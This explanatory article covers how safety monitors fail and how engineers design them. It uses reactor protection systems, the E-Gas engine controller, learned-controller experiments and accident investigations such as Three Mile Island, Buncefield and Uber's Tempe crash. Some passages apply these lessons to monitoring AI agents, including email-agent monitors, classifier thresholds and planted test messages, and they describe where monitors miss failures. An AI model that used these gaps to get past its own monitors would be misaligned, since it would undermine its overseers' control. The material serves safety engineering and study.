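A proxy can't be perfect in this sense either. In May 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their instrument displays went blank. A monitor had flagged a data link as faulty and triggered an automatic reset, because the link was reporting a roll rate above 40 degrees per second, which the designers had considered implausible. The monitor worked as specified, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a measured condition matches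 the event it stands for better on some demands than on others. The match therefore has a reliability, which no proof about the monitor's logic can improve.

That monitor's mistake was a false alarm, and the bound above covers only missed detections. A false alarm doesn't require A to fail, so its probability isn't multiplied by A's small chance of failing. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that a 1 in 1,000 chance of imperfection is good enough for missed detections. If false alarms are dangerous, the corresponding chance may have to be as low as 1 in a million, unless tests show that even an imperfect monitor would rarely raise one.

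Rushby, in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, proposes building monitors of this kind for aircraft and cars that use machine learning. The learned system would fly or drive, and a simple monitor would check its behaviour against explicit rules, such as those in a highway code. Rushby argues that checking is much easier than doing. For example, a car's monitor only has to make sure that nothing is in the way, without finding the lane. But it must still know what is around the car, and Rushby presents the proposal as still needing research.

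### A fixed monitor and a controller that keeps learning

A developer could estimate how often an imperfect monitor will miss a dangerous situation by multiplying two measurements: how often the system creates dangerous situations and the share of them that the monitor misses. This shortcut would let the developer update only the first number after retraining the system. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022), a study from the University of Florence and City, University of London, tested whether the shortcut is safe.

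Terrosi and colleagues trained a neural network to drive a car in CARLA, a traffic simulator, and saved a version at each of five stages of training. The monitor was a conventional program without machine learning. It tracked objects ahead with a laser scanner, which the network did not use, and braked hard if a collision was close. The researchers combined 150 trips, four levels of traffic and four random seeds into 2,400 scenarios. In each scenario, every version of the network drove without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. If it crashed, they replayed the drive with the monitor able to brake in the last two seconds before impact, to see whether the monitor would have prevented the crash.

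The table gives the results for streets with twice the standard number of vehicles.

| Stage of training | Crashes per km without monitor | Share of crashes prevented | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 71% | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 71% | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 73% | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.20 |

The monitor made every version safer. Without it, the fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second, but when both versions had the monitor, the fifth crashed 18% more often. Further training had removed many of the crashes that the monitor could have prevented anyway, and a larger share of the remaining crashes were ones it could not prevent. Across all four traffic levels, a developer who measured the monitor's performance with the second version and assumed it would be the same with the fifth would have underestimated the fifth version's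 crash rate by 39%.

Even after the last stage of training, the simulated car crashed about every two kilometres. This gave Terrosi and colleagues plenty of crashes to count, but it also means that the figures don't carry over to real cars. Because the monitor could brake only in the last two seconds before a crash, the simulation left out any accidents that false alarms might have caused. Terrosi and colleagues claim only to have shown that the effect exists, and they don't know how common it is.

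A second example suggests that this effect isn't limited to one simulated car. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to put a cube in a tray. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, judged from a picture whether each attempt succeeded. The judge stayed the same throughout and had no influence on the training. One common failure was a "hover", in which the gripper never let go of the cube. With training, the success rate rose from 66.8% to 97.0%, but the share of hovers that the judge mistook for successes also rose, from 31.1% to 50.0%.

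The shape of the tray may explain this. The camera can see the gap under the cube when the gripper holds it above the rim, but the rim hides the gap when the cube is lower. In a separate test, the judge accepted none of 160 hovers above the rim and 148 of 160 below it. After training, more of the remaining hovers were below the rim. This result also comes from a simple simulated controller, and part of the shift came from how the controller was updated, even when training did not select for success.

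In the robot arm experiment, undetected hovers still fell from 5.0% of attempts to 0.9%, whereas undetected crashes rose between the second and fifth versions of the car. The share of failures that the monitor missed grew by a factor of about 1.6 for both, from 25% to 40% for the car and from 31% to 50% for the arm. The results differed because the improved controller made hovers nine times rarer, which more than made up for the weaker monitor, while the car's crashes fell by only a quarter. Improving a system makes the system and its monitor together less safe whenever the share of missed failures grows by a larger factor than the failures shrink.

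Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers need to test the system and its monitor together after every change to the learned part. This takes much more work than testing each separately, and the work increases as the system improves, because there are fewer failures to measure the monitor on. In 10,000 attempts, the untrained robot arm hovered 1,592 times, and the trained one only 175 times.

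## Engineering practice: reactor protection and engine control

In the driving simulation, the program that braked was separate from the network that drove. Nuclear reactors have a similar division. Control systems run the plant from day to day, while a protection system shuts the reactor down or starts emergency cooling when a measurement goes out of bounds. A reactor changes far more slowly than a neural network in training, and engineers have had more than half a century to work out the requirements for the equipment that monitors it.

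The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets minimum requirements in *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, an appendix to its regulations. The regulations also make IEEE 603, a standard for reactor safety systems from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, legally binding. The NRC's *Instrumentation and Controls*, a staff review of NuScale's application for a small reactor design, as revised in April 2025, still applies the standard's 1991 edition. Together, the criteria and the standard contain all three demands.

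| Demand | Source | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the property itself | IEEE 603, clause 6.4 | As far as feasible and practical, inputs come from signals that directly measure the desired variables |
| Reveal the monitor's own failures | Criterion 21 | Staff can test the system periodically while the reactor runs, one channel at a time |
| Fail safe | Criterion 23 | On disconnection, loss of power or compressed air, or conditions such as fire, steam and radiation, the system goes to a safe state or to another state that the designer has shown to be acceptable |

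### Direct measurement, where it is feasible

A protection system can monitor coolant flow through the core more directly with a flow meter in the pipe than by checking that the pumps have power, because a pump with power may have a broken shaft. Operators also need direct readings, as they found at Three Mile Island in 1979, where a lamp showed the command sent to a valve rather than the valve's position.

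The qualifier "as far as feasible" is needed because nobody can measure the target property completely. Reactor fuel must not overheat, but a large core contains tens of thousands of fuel rods, too many to fit each with a thermometer at its hottest point. Protection systems therefore measure neutrons, coolant temperature, pressure and flow, and physical calculations relate these readings to the condition of the fuel. The readings are proxies backed by well-tested theory, somewhat like the conditions ModelPlex derives for a water tank.

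Under the NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std. 603* (2007), reviewers check that the designer has stated, for each variable that triggers protective action, the range and accuracy of the measurement, how fast the variable may change and how quickly the system must respond. If the variable differs from place to place, the designer must also justify the number and location of the sensors. Core power, for example, can be higher on one side of the core than the other, so a single good detector in the wrong place could miss the danger.

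### Two votes out of four

A channel consists of a sensor and the electronics that compare its reading with a threshold. When the reading crosses the threshold, the channel votes for a trip, or automatic shutdown. Under two-out-of-four voting, the reactor trips when any two of four channels vote for it. Westinghouse's *Plant Protection System*, a manufacturer's description, shows every channel sending its vote to two or four duplicate sets of voting logic, so the protection doesn't depend on a single set of logic either.

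An example with invented numbers shows why designers choose this arrangement. Suppose each channel has a 1% chance of being dead when it is needed and a 1% chance of voting for a trip without cause. If the channels fail independently, the results are as follows.

| Votes needed for a trip | Chance of missing a real emergency | Chance of a needless trip |
|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
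| One out of two | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Two out of two | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two out of three | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 3,400 |
| Two out of four | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 1,700 |

With two channels, the designer can only reduce missed emergencies by accepting more needless trips, or the reverse. Two-out-of-three voting reduces both compared with a single channel. Adding a fourth channel makes missed emergencies much rarer but roughly doubles the needless trips.

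The fourth channel is also useful during testing. To test a channel, a technician feeds it a simulated signal and confirms that it votes at the right value, but the channel can't monitor the reactor during the test. In a four-channel system, the technician can bypass it, which leaves two-out-of-three voting among the others, so the protection still works if one of them fails. In a three-channel system, a bypass would leave two channels, both of which would have to work. The technician therefore usually sets the tested channel to "trip" instead, and then one false vote from either of the others shuts the reactor down. Criterion 21 requires that taking a channel out of service not remove the minimum redundancy, unless the designer can show in some other way that the system remains reliable enough.

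Testing each channel separately reveals a loss of redundancy that a test of the whole system would miss. A four-channel system with one dead channel still trips on demand, so it would pass the whole-system test.

Between tests, operators compare the four sensors' readings. The sensors measure the same quantity, so their readings should roughly agree, and one that has drifted stands out. This check works because the sensors drift separately. Comparing four copies of one classifier would not reveal the disclosures it misses, because all four would miss the same ones.

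The figures in the table also assume that the channels fail independently. If a tenth of each channel's dangerous failures disabled all four channels, the chance of missing an emergency would be about 1 in 1,000, or 250 times the figure in the table. Criterion 22 therefore calls for different kinds of components and principles of operation where practical. For example, a power surge raises both the neutron count and the coolant temperature, so thermometers can still detect it if the neutron detectors fail. In its 2007 guidance, the NRC was particularly concerned about digital systems, because they share data and equipment more than older electronics did and a programming error can make duplicate hardware fail together.

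Reviewers also assume that any equipment not built to withstand an accident will either fail or work, whichever makes matters worse. They add every failure the accident would cause and one more random failure, and the protection system must still do its job. Under the *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, several failures that follow from one occurrence count as one, so the system must still work if two channels fail because their shared power supply fails.

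### Shutdown on loss of power

In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. To trip the reactor, the protection system opens the circuit breakers that feed the magnets. The rods drop into the core within a few seconds and stop the chain reaction. A power cut or a broken supply wire has the same effect. The channels commonly work the same way. Each sends a steady signal and votes for a trip by stopping it, so a disconnected channel counts as one vote for a trip.

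The National Academies' *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997) notes that protection systems send the equipment they command to preset conditions in which the plant can safely remain for a long time, rather than adjusting it. Once an action starts, it goes to completion, and reviewers check the logic diagrams for "seal-in" features that keep it going even if the reading returns to normal. The boiler's lockout similarly prevents a flickering reading from restarting the burner.

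A tripped reactor still needs cooling, because radioactive decay continues to heat the fuel, at first with roughly 6% of full power. In most existing plants, the pumps that remove this heat run on electricity, so losing power can't put them into a safe state. To keep the cooling running, Criterion 17 requires on-site electricity supplies, including batteries, and two physically independent circuits from the grid, one of which must be available within seconds of a loss of coolant. Similarly, cutting power to an AI agent that has moved half of a customer database to a new server stops it from doing anything further, but a person or another system still has to finish or reverse the move.

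### How engineers derive a trip setpoint

The setpoint is the threshold at which a channel votes for a trip. Engineers derive it by working backwards from the damage they want to prevent. The numbers in this example are invented and given as percentages of the reactor's full power.

The safety limit is the value beyond which the fuel, or another barrier that contains radioactive material, may suffer damage. Suppose it is 120. A trip that began at 120 would come too late, because power can go on rising while the electronics respond, the breakers open and the rods fall. Engineers simulate the accidents that the plant must withstand and find how far power could climb during this delay. If the answer is 5, the trip has to begin by the time true power reaches 115. That figure is the analytical limit. (In real plants the safety limit often concerns a different quantity from the one the channel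 measures, such as fuel temperature, and the simulation also has to connect the two.)

The channel doesn't know the true power, only its own reading. Suppose the reading can be wrong by 3 because of instrument error, and by another 2 because of drift since the last calibration. Engineers combine independent errors as a root sum of squares:

√(3² + 2²) = √13 ≈ 3.6

115 − 3.6 = 111.4, which they round down to a setpoint of 111

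Adding the errors would give an allowance of 5 and a setpoint of 110, but independent errors seldom reach their full size in the same direction at the same time. If each figure covers 95% of cases and the errors are normally distributed, an allowance of 3.6 covers 95% of the combined errors. Only a reading that is too low delays the trip, and that accounts for half of the remaining 5%, so a single channel set at exactly 111.4 would vote too late about once in 40 times. With two-out-of-four voting, the trip would be late only if at least three channels were late together, which would happen about once in 16,000 times if their errors were independent.

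Engineers subtract an error in full when its direction is known, because squaring it and combining it with the others would understate it. If hot steam always makes the sensor read 1 too low, the calculation is 115 − 1 − 3.6 = 110.4, which gives a setpoint of 110.

Each calibration tests the allowance for drift. Suppose a technician finds that a channel set at 111 now votes at 114. It has drifted by 3, but the calculation allowed only 2. With no other error, the channel would still vote below 115, but instrument error could delay its vote until true power reached 117. Somebody then has to find out why it drifted, and perhaps calibrate such channels more often or lower their setpoints.

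A much lower setpoint would better protect against late trips, but the reactor normally runs at 100, so small fluctuations would shut it down needlessly. Each needless trip stops the supply of electricity and puts the equipment through a sudden change of temperature and pressure. Halving the two errors with better instruments would shrink the allowance to 1.8 and let engineers raise the setpoint to 113, reducing needless trips without weakening the protection.

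The NRC requires an analytical limit for every variable that triggers protective action, and its reviewers check that there is enough margin between that limit and the setpoint. No physical law connects a score of 0.8 from a classifier that reads email to a disclosure, so nobody can calculate a similar limit for the score, and its threshold has to come from statistics.

### E-Gas: three levels in a car's engine controller

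Four separate channels and a set of voting logic would cost too much for an ordinary car. In a car with an electronic throttle, software reads the accelerator pedal's position and sets how far the throttle opens, so a software or processor fault could make the car accelerate when the driver hasn't asked it to. A working group of German carmakers published a common three-level design to guard against this hazard, called the E-Gas monitoring concept.

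Level 1 is the software that runs the engine. It reads the pedal, works out how much torque (turning force) the driver wants, and controls the throttle, fuel and ignition. It also checks its sensors for implausible readings.

Level 2 is a separate program that compares the torque the engine is permitted to produce with the torque it is actually producing. It calculates the permitted torque from the pedal position and from legitimate requests by other systems, such as cruise control. Few cars have a torque sensor, so level 2 estimates the actual torque from measurements such as engine speed and airflow into the engine. If actual torque exceeds permitted torque for more than a fraction of a second, level 2 limits the engine, for example by cutting power to the throttle motor. Its calculation can be much simpler than level 1's because it needs only an upper bound and doesn't have to make the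 engine run smoothly or keep the exhaust clean. The pedal has two sensors because a single faulty sensor could give both levels the same wrong reading.

Levels 1 and 2 run on the same processor to save money, so a damaged processor could corrupt both. Level 3 deals with this common-cause failure by using a second, much simpler chip to test the processor. The chip sends the processor a number that changes each round. The processor uses the number as input to a set of test calculations that exercise the kinds of instructions level 2 depends on, and it must return the right answer within a set time. A plain "still running" pulse would be weaker evidence, because a processor stuck in a loop might keep sending it. After several wrong or badly timed answers, the second chip cuts power to the throttle through a connection that doesn't depend on the processor.

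The processor also tests the second chip. From time to time it gives a wrong answer on purpose and checks that the chip has counted an error. Without this test, a chip that had stopped checking answers would look the same as one that kept receiving correct ones.

When the throttle motor loses power, springs move the throttle to a nearly closed position. The engine keeps running at or a little above idling speed, so the driver still has power steering and can pull over. Stopping the engine completely would be more dangerous on a motorway.

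Correct answers at level 3 show that the processor calculates properly, but not that the engineers chose the right formula for permitted torque. If that formula allows too much, all three levels can work perfectly while the car accelerates. The retailer with the email agent could use the same layout, with the same limitation, by having a separate machine send the monitor a different planted message each time and release outgoing mail only while correct verdicts kept arriving.

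### Safety performance indicators for self-driving cars

No single number like 115% of full power separates safe driving from unsafe driving. UL 4600, Underwriters Laboratories' 2020 standard for autonomous vehicles, starts from a company's argument that its own vehicle is safe. This argument, called a safety case, consists of claims, reasons for believing them and supporting evidence. Koopman, an engineer who led much of the work on the standard, gives "System avoids pedestrians" as an example of a claim (Koopman, 2021). It depends on smaller claims: the vehicle detects pedestrians, manoeuvres around those it detects, and stops if it can't.

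A safety performance indicator tests such a claim against what happens on the road. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) describes it as a measurement compared with a threshold to determine whether the claim still has support. Suppose a company claims that, at most once per million kilometres, its cars fail to detect a pedestrian in time to stop. If its fleet records three such events per million kilometres, the claim is false, even if every pedestrian stepped aside and nobody was hurt. The company then has to improve the cars or revise the argument. Counting these events gives an earlier warning than counting collisions, which are rarer and can hurt people before the company learns of the problem.

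Indicators don't intervene, and they may need months of driving to yield a result, so they aren't runtime monitors in the narrow sense. But they can test a company's beliefs about its monitors. In the driving simulation, the share of crashes that the braking monitor prevented fell from 75% to 60% as the network improved. An indicator with a threshold of 70% would have exposed the drop. This share would be harder to measure on a real road, because somebody would have to judge which sudden stops had prevented a crash and which were false alarms.

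An indicator also counts only recorded events. A car that never noticed a pedestrian would log nothing, so its indicator would look excellent. The company needs another source for the count, such as people who review a sample of the recordings or a second sensor that the driving software doesn't use.

### Standards as evidence

A car can comply with UL 4600 and still be unsafe. UL states that the standard sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk. According to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, the standard's 281 pages concern the quality of the safety argument and do not prescribe a test of the vehicle.

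Reactor rules prescribe much more about the design, but they don't provide a measured success rate either. The NRC accepts a protection system based on design rules, such as the requirement to survive any single failure. Its staff treat calculated reliability as extra reassurance and will not accept it on its own. Software is part of the difficulty, because the calculations for random hardware failures don't apply to it. The 2007 guidance instead suggests examining how the developers worked and testing the program under a wide range of conditions.

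These rules come from engineering judgement built up over decades and revised after accidents. Designers of boilers, reactors and car engines arrived at similar arrangements despite different hazards and budgets, which is some evidence in the rules' favour. But nobody has done a controlled comparison of accidents in reactors with and without Criterion 21. Serious emergencies are also too rare, and too many other things have changed over the years, for accident records to show how much protection each rule adds. A company that copies these designs for an AI agent has sound reasons for doing so, but it still has to measure how well its own monitor works.

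The introduction to the *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* lists questions that the criteria don't yet settle, including how to deal with systematic failures that disable duplicate equipment at the same time. The 1991 edition of IEEE 603 has no separate clause on these common-cause failures. The 2018 edition does, and its central requirement is that designers address any that could degrade or defeat a safety function. The NRC already had a policy to that effect, and in *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) it proposed to make the requirement binding.

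Regulators can also decide that older rules are too strict. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a July 2026 proposal, would let designers depart from the General Design Criteria without applying for an exemption. The agency estimates that the whole package, which includes many other changes, would save it and the industry a net $1.86 billion. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* quotes the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying the changes would remove "unnecessary conservatism". Nieh expected the commissioners to consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

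## Accident investigations: five protective systems that failed

Much of what engineers know about how monitors fail comes from accidents. Investigators can test the equipment, replay its records and question the people who relied on it. This section describes five accidents. Public bodies investigated four of them, which happened at a nuclear power station, at a petrol depot, on a metro line and during a test drive of a self-driving car. The fifth also involved a self-driving car, and the company that ran it commissioned the investigation.

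### Three Mile Island: a lamp that showed the command

Early on 28 March 1979, a fault in the water supply to Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania raised the pressure in the reactor's cooling system. A relief valve opened to let off steam, as designed, and within seconds the protection system shut the reactor down. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open and coolant kept escaping.

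The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), chaired by John Kemeny, found that the valve had also stuck open a year earlier. The plant then installed a lamp in the control room, but the lamp showed only that the controls had sent the valve a signal to close. It was therefore misleading only when the valve stuck, which was the failure it was meant to reveal. Like the boiler's gas valve, this one was designed to close when it lost power, but that design does not protect against a jam.

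The operators had other evidence. The pipe downstream of the valve was hot, a sign of escaping steam, but a slight leak had kept it hot for weeks and they were used to high readings. They also watched the water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling system and partly filled with steam. Normally this is the only steam in the system, so if coolant leaks away, the level in the tank falls. But the stuck valve was at the top of the pressuriser. As the pressure dropped, water elsewhere in the system began to boil, and the new steam pushed water up into the tank, so the level rose even though the reactor was losing water.

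Emergency pumps had started automatically, but the operators believed the system held too much water and cut them back. According to TMIA's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, a campaign group's account, some 32,000 gallons of coolant, over a third of the total, escaped in the first 100 minutes. The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, and about half the core melted.

The automatic protection had worked, and the operators overrode it because they trusted a proxy. The President's Commission agreed that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if they had left the emergency cooling on, but it rejected "operator error" as the fundamental cause. The lamp had contributed to their confusion, and the commission found that nobody had specifically trained them in the dangers of coolant reaching its boiling point in the core.

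The NRC then made direct indication compulsory. Item II.D.3 of NUREG-0737, its 1980 list of post-accident requirements, requires either a reliable detector of the valve's position or a reliable reading of flow in the pipe downstream. Measuring flow is arguably better, because operators need to know whether coolant is escaping, and a valve in the closed position may still leak. The NRC also required instruments to warn operators when the coolant is close to boiling.

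### Buncefield: a test lever that disabled the switch

On the night of 10 December 2005, petrol was flowing into Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London. *Buncefield*, an account of the accident's causes by the British regulators' Competent Authority Strategic Management Group, describes two protections against overfilling. Employees monitored the petrol level on a gauge, and an independent high-level switch was meant to stop the filling automatically if the level rose too high.

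The gauge stuck at about three in the morning. Its three alarms for rising levels all used its reading, which had stopped below the lowest alarm level, so none of them went off. The switch didn't work either. Petrol began to spill from the roof about two and a half hours later, and the vapour exploded just after six. More than 40 people were injured, but nobody died.

A stuck gauge gives a believable reading, so a threshold on the level alone can't detect the fault. A check like ModelPlex's, which compares successive readings with the known inflow, could have detected it within minutes, because the level in a filling tank has to rise. People at the depot also knew about the problem. Human Factors 101, a website on human error in industry, reports that the gauge had stuck intermittently since a service in August, and that neither the site's managers nor the maintenance contractors responded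 effectively.

The switch failed because of a lever that its makers had added for testing. The depot's original switches, from the early 1980s, had no built-in test. On the newer type, a technician could use the lever to simulate a high level and confirm that the switch responded. Between tests, a padlock had to hold the lever in its working position. Without it, the lever could drop to a position in which rising petrol no longer operated the switch. Elliott's slides *CAST Analysis Of The Buncefield Incident* (2016) trace the switch from its manufacturer, TAV, through the contractor that built it into the shutdown system, to the depot. A padlock is easy to mistake for protection against tampering. TAV never explained its importance to the installer, the maintenance contractor or the site operator, and nobody fitted one.

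The usual calculation assumes that each test leaves the device working. Suppose that one test in 100 leaves it disabled until the next test. The device is then disabled 1% of the time, however often technicians test it. For a device with two dangerous failures per million hours and a yearly test, this would raise the average probability of failure on demand from 0.0088 to about 0.019. Monthly tests would cut the 0.0088 to 0.0007 but leave the added 0.01 unchanged. Technicians can reduce that added probability only by checking the device's condition after the test as well as its response during it. The same applies to a software monitor that somebody switches to test mode and forgets to switch back.

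In March 2007, the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board made 25 recommendations in its report *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites*. The first 16 are about keeping fuel in the tank, and the report calls for high-integrity systems to do it. According to HSE's *Buncefield response*, the authorities also secured convictions against five companies, which had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs.

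### Fort Totten: a false signal on an empty-looking track

Metro lines commonly use track circuits to keep trains apart. *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), explains how they work. Electrical equipment divides the track into blocks between 39 and 1,565 feet long. A transmitter at one end of each block sends a coded signal through the rails to a receiver at the other end. If the signal arrives with the right code and enough strength, it holds up a relay (an electrically operated switch), and the block counts as vacant. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the signal from the receiver. The relay drops, the block counts as occupied, and the control system slows or stops the trains behind.

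Like the flame detector's current, the signal must be present before anything may proceed, so most faults stop trains needlessly. The dangerous fault is one that lets the signal reach the receiver by some other route.

| Condition of the block | Signal at the receiver | Block counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Present | Vacant |
| Train in the block | Absent | Occupied |
| Empty, with a broken wire or no power | Absent | Occupied (false alarm) |
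| Train in the block, with a spurious signal | Present | Vacant (missed detection) |

On 17 June 2009, a crew near Washington's Fort Totten station replaced a part that connects one of these transmitters to the rails. The new part had slightly different electrical properties, so the crew raised the transmitter's power from 30% to 55%, well within its normal range. But the transmitter's amplifier also produced bursts of unwanted oscillation, and at the new setting they were strong enough to reach the receiver through the metal equipment rack, bypassing the rails. The receiver accepted them because they were synchronized with the genuine signal. When investigators set the power to 60%, or back to 30%, the circuit detected trains again.

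For five days the circuit failed to detect almost every train. The control system sends trains their permitted speed through the rails, but only in blocks it registers as occupied, so an undetected train received no speed command. As another fail-safe feature, the equipment on board stops the train when there is no command. Most trains had enough momentum to roll through the 738-foot block into the next one, where the system detected them again, and this hid the danger. On 22 June, a train slowed by congestion entered the block at about 25 mph and stopped entirely inside it. The control system registered an empty block and sent the next train a 55 mph speed command. Nine people died in the collision and 52 went to hospital. Stopping when the signal disappears is normally safe, but here it left a train standing where the system couldn't detect it.

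The control centre's software raised an alarm whenever the block's readings made no sense. Across the network, it raised about 8,000 of these alarms a week, or one every 76 seconds, mostly from about 100 of the 3,000 track circuits. The Metro had classed them as minor, so the software cleared each one after a minute if nobody responded. Faulty readings also produced more than 1,000 "ghost trains" a week on the controllers' screens. To remove them, the software deleted any train whose readings vanished for 30 seconds, without raising an alarm. It would also delete a real train that the circuits had lost. The NTSB concluded that so many alarms would have thoroughly desensitised the controllers, and that nobody could have expected them to foresee the collision.

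The Metro had been warned four years earlier. In June 2005, a circuit near Rosslyn station failed to detect two stopped trains in succession, and the drivers behind them braked by hand, stopping about 50 and 20 feet short. Engineers then discovered that a faulty circuit could pass the usual test, in which a technician lays a conductor across the rails to imitate a train's axle. The standard procedure required this at only one place, ten feet from the transmitter, but the Rosslyn circuit failed in the middle. The Metro issued a bulletin requiring a test in the middle as well, but none of the technicians the NTSB interviewed knew of it. The leader of the crew at Fort Totten said that she had tested the circuit there in three places and that it had passed. Maintenance staff also tested it soon after the repair, using the old procedure, and considered it safe. In tests after the accident, the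 circuit detected the conductor at the transmitter's end but never in the middle.

The engineers had also written a program to search the system's records for lost trains. A four-car train can't clear one block within three seconds of entering the next, so the program looked for blocks that became vacant that quickly, where the circuit had probably stopped detecting the train. The engineers ran the program weekly for about a year, then handed it to the maintenance department with advice to run it monthly. Some managers later said that their staff had done so, but the Metro found no records of it.

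Even a monthly run would have had only about a one-in-six chance of falling within the five days before the accident. It would have been much more likely to reveal other faulty circuits, which might have led engineers to the cause. One circuit on the other side of the station had repeatedly failed to detect trains since December 2007. The Rosslyn circuit had done so since at least October 1988, when the surviving records begin. For almost 17 years, either no train had stopped in the wrong place with another close behind it, or nobody had reported it.

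After the accident, engineers ran the program, which searched old records, twice a day and began developing a version that would warn within minutes. They first had to reduce its false alarms. They also considered letting it cut the speed commands to the affected blocks, so that it would intervene as well as warn. Technicians tested 1,482 circuits for the oscillation and found the dangerous pattern in 82, though the Metro judged it strong enough to need correction in only eight. The NTSB wanted the whole generation of equipment permanently removed. It also pointed out that a 1980 study of how trains might collide had not considered failures inside the train control system.

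### Tempe: a second's delay to avoid false alarms

Uber's engineers took the opposite approach to false alarms by making their system wait before it acted. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of the company's self-driving test cars, a modified Volvo with an employee in the driver's seat, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's records.

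| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | State of the driving system |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Laser scanner classifies her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 44.8 to 44.7 | Classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | New classification: bicycle, stationary |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer round it |
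| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle in the car's path; system recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Suppression ends; alert sounds and a gentle slowdown begins |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Employee takes the steering wheel |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in plenty of time. But the software discarded her earlier positions whenever it changed her classification, so it kept treating her as a new object that wasn't moving into the car's path. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Avoiding a collision required predicting whether an object would enter the car's path, and the software made that prediction depend on classifying the object.

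The one-second suppression applied to emergencies that needed hard braking. It gave the system time to check the hazard or the employee time to take over, although the system did not alert the employee when the suppression began. Uber said it feared that false alarms would make the car perform needless extreme manoeuvres. That fear was reasonable, because in 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its test cars in self-driving mode, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of these collisions followed sudden braking.

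Removing the delay alone would not have made the system brake hard, because Uber had programmed it to do so only if that would avoid the collision altogether, not to soften an impact. Uber had also limited how quickly braking could build up, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to reach, and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking immediately within that limit would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 35 mph. With the limit four times higher, as Uber later set it, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. Together, the late recognition, the delay and the two restrictions on braking made the emergency response almost useless.

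The Volvo's own emergency braking was a separate, simpler monitor of the kind Rushby recommends for learned drivers. It might have helped, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. In a simulation by Volvo, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movements and cut the speed below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed ideal sensors. But when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, the same model of car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

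That left the employee as the main safeguard. She looked towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, for about a third of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked back at the road about a second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, with Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor. A camera in the car recorded where she was looking, so Uber could have detected her inattention, but it checked such recordings only occasionally, and the investigators found no evidence that anyone there had examined hers before the crash. Some months before the accident, Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one.

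By the time testing resumed in December 2018, Uber had removed the one-second suppression and let the car brake hard even if that would only soften a crash. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. Uber also moved its radars to a different frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, restored the second crew member, and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. It reported no rise in false alarms, but the cars were now limited to 25 mph instead of 45. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre can be reasonable in a system still under development, but objected that Uber had also removed other layers of protection.

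### San Francisco: a safe manoeuvre in the wrong situation

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her 20 feet (Fortune, 2024). She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes, and the IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* summarises the firm's findings. Before the first collision, the car had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other vehicle. Afterwards it classified its collision with her as a side impact, so it headed for the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*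 lists three errors behind that decision: the car failed to detect the woman's location, misjudged which part of the car had hit her and was wrong about its own position.

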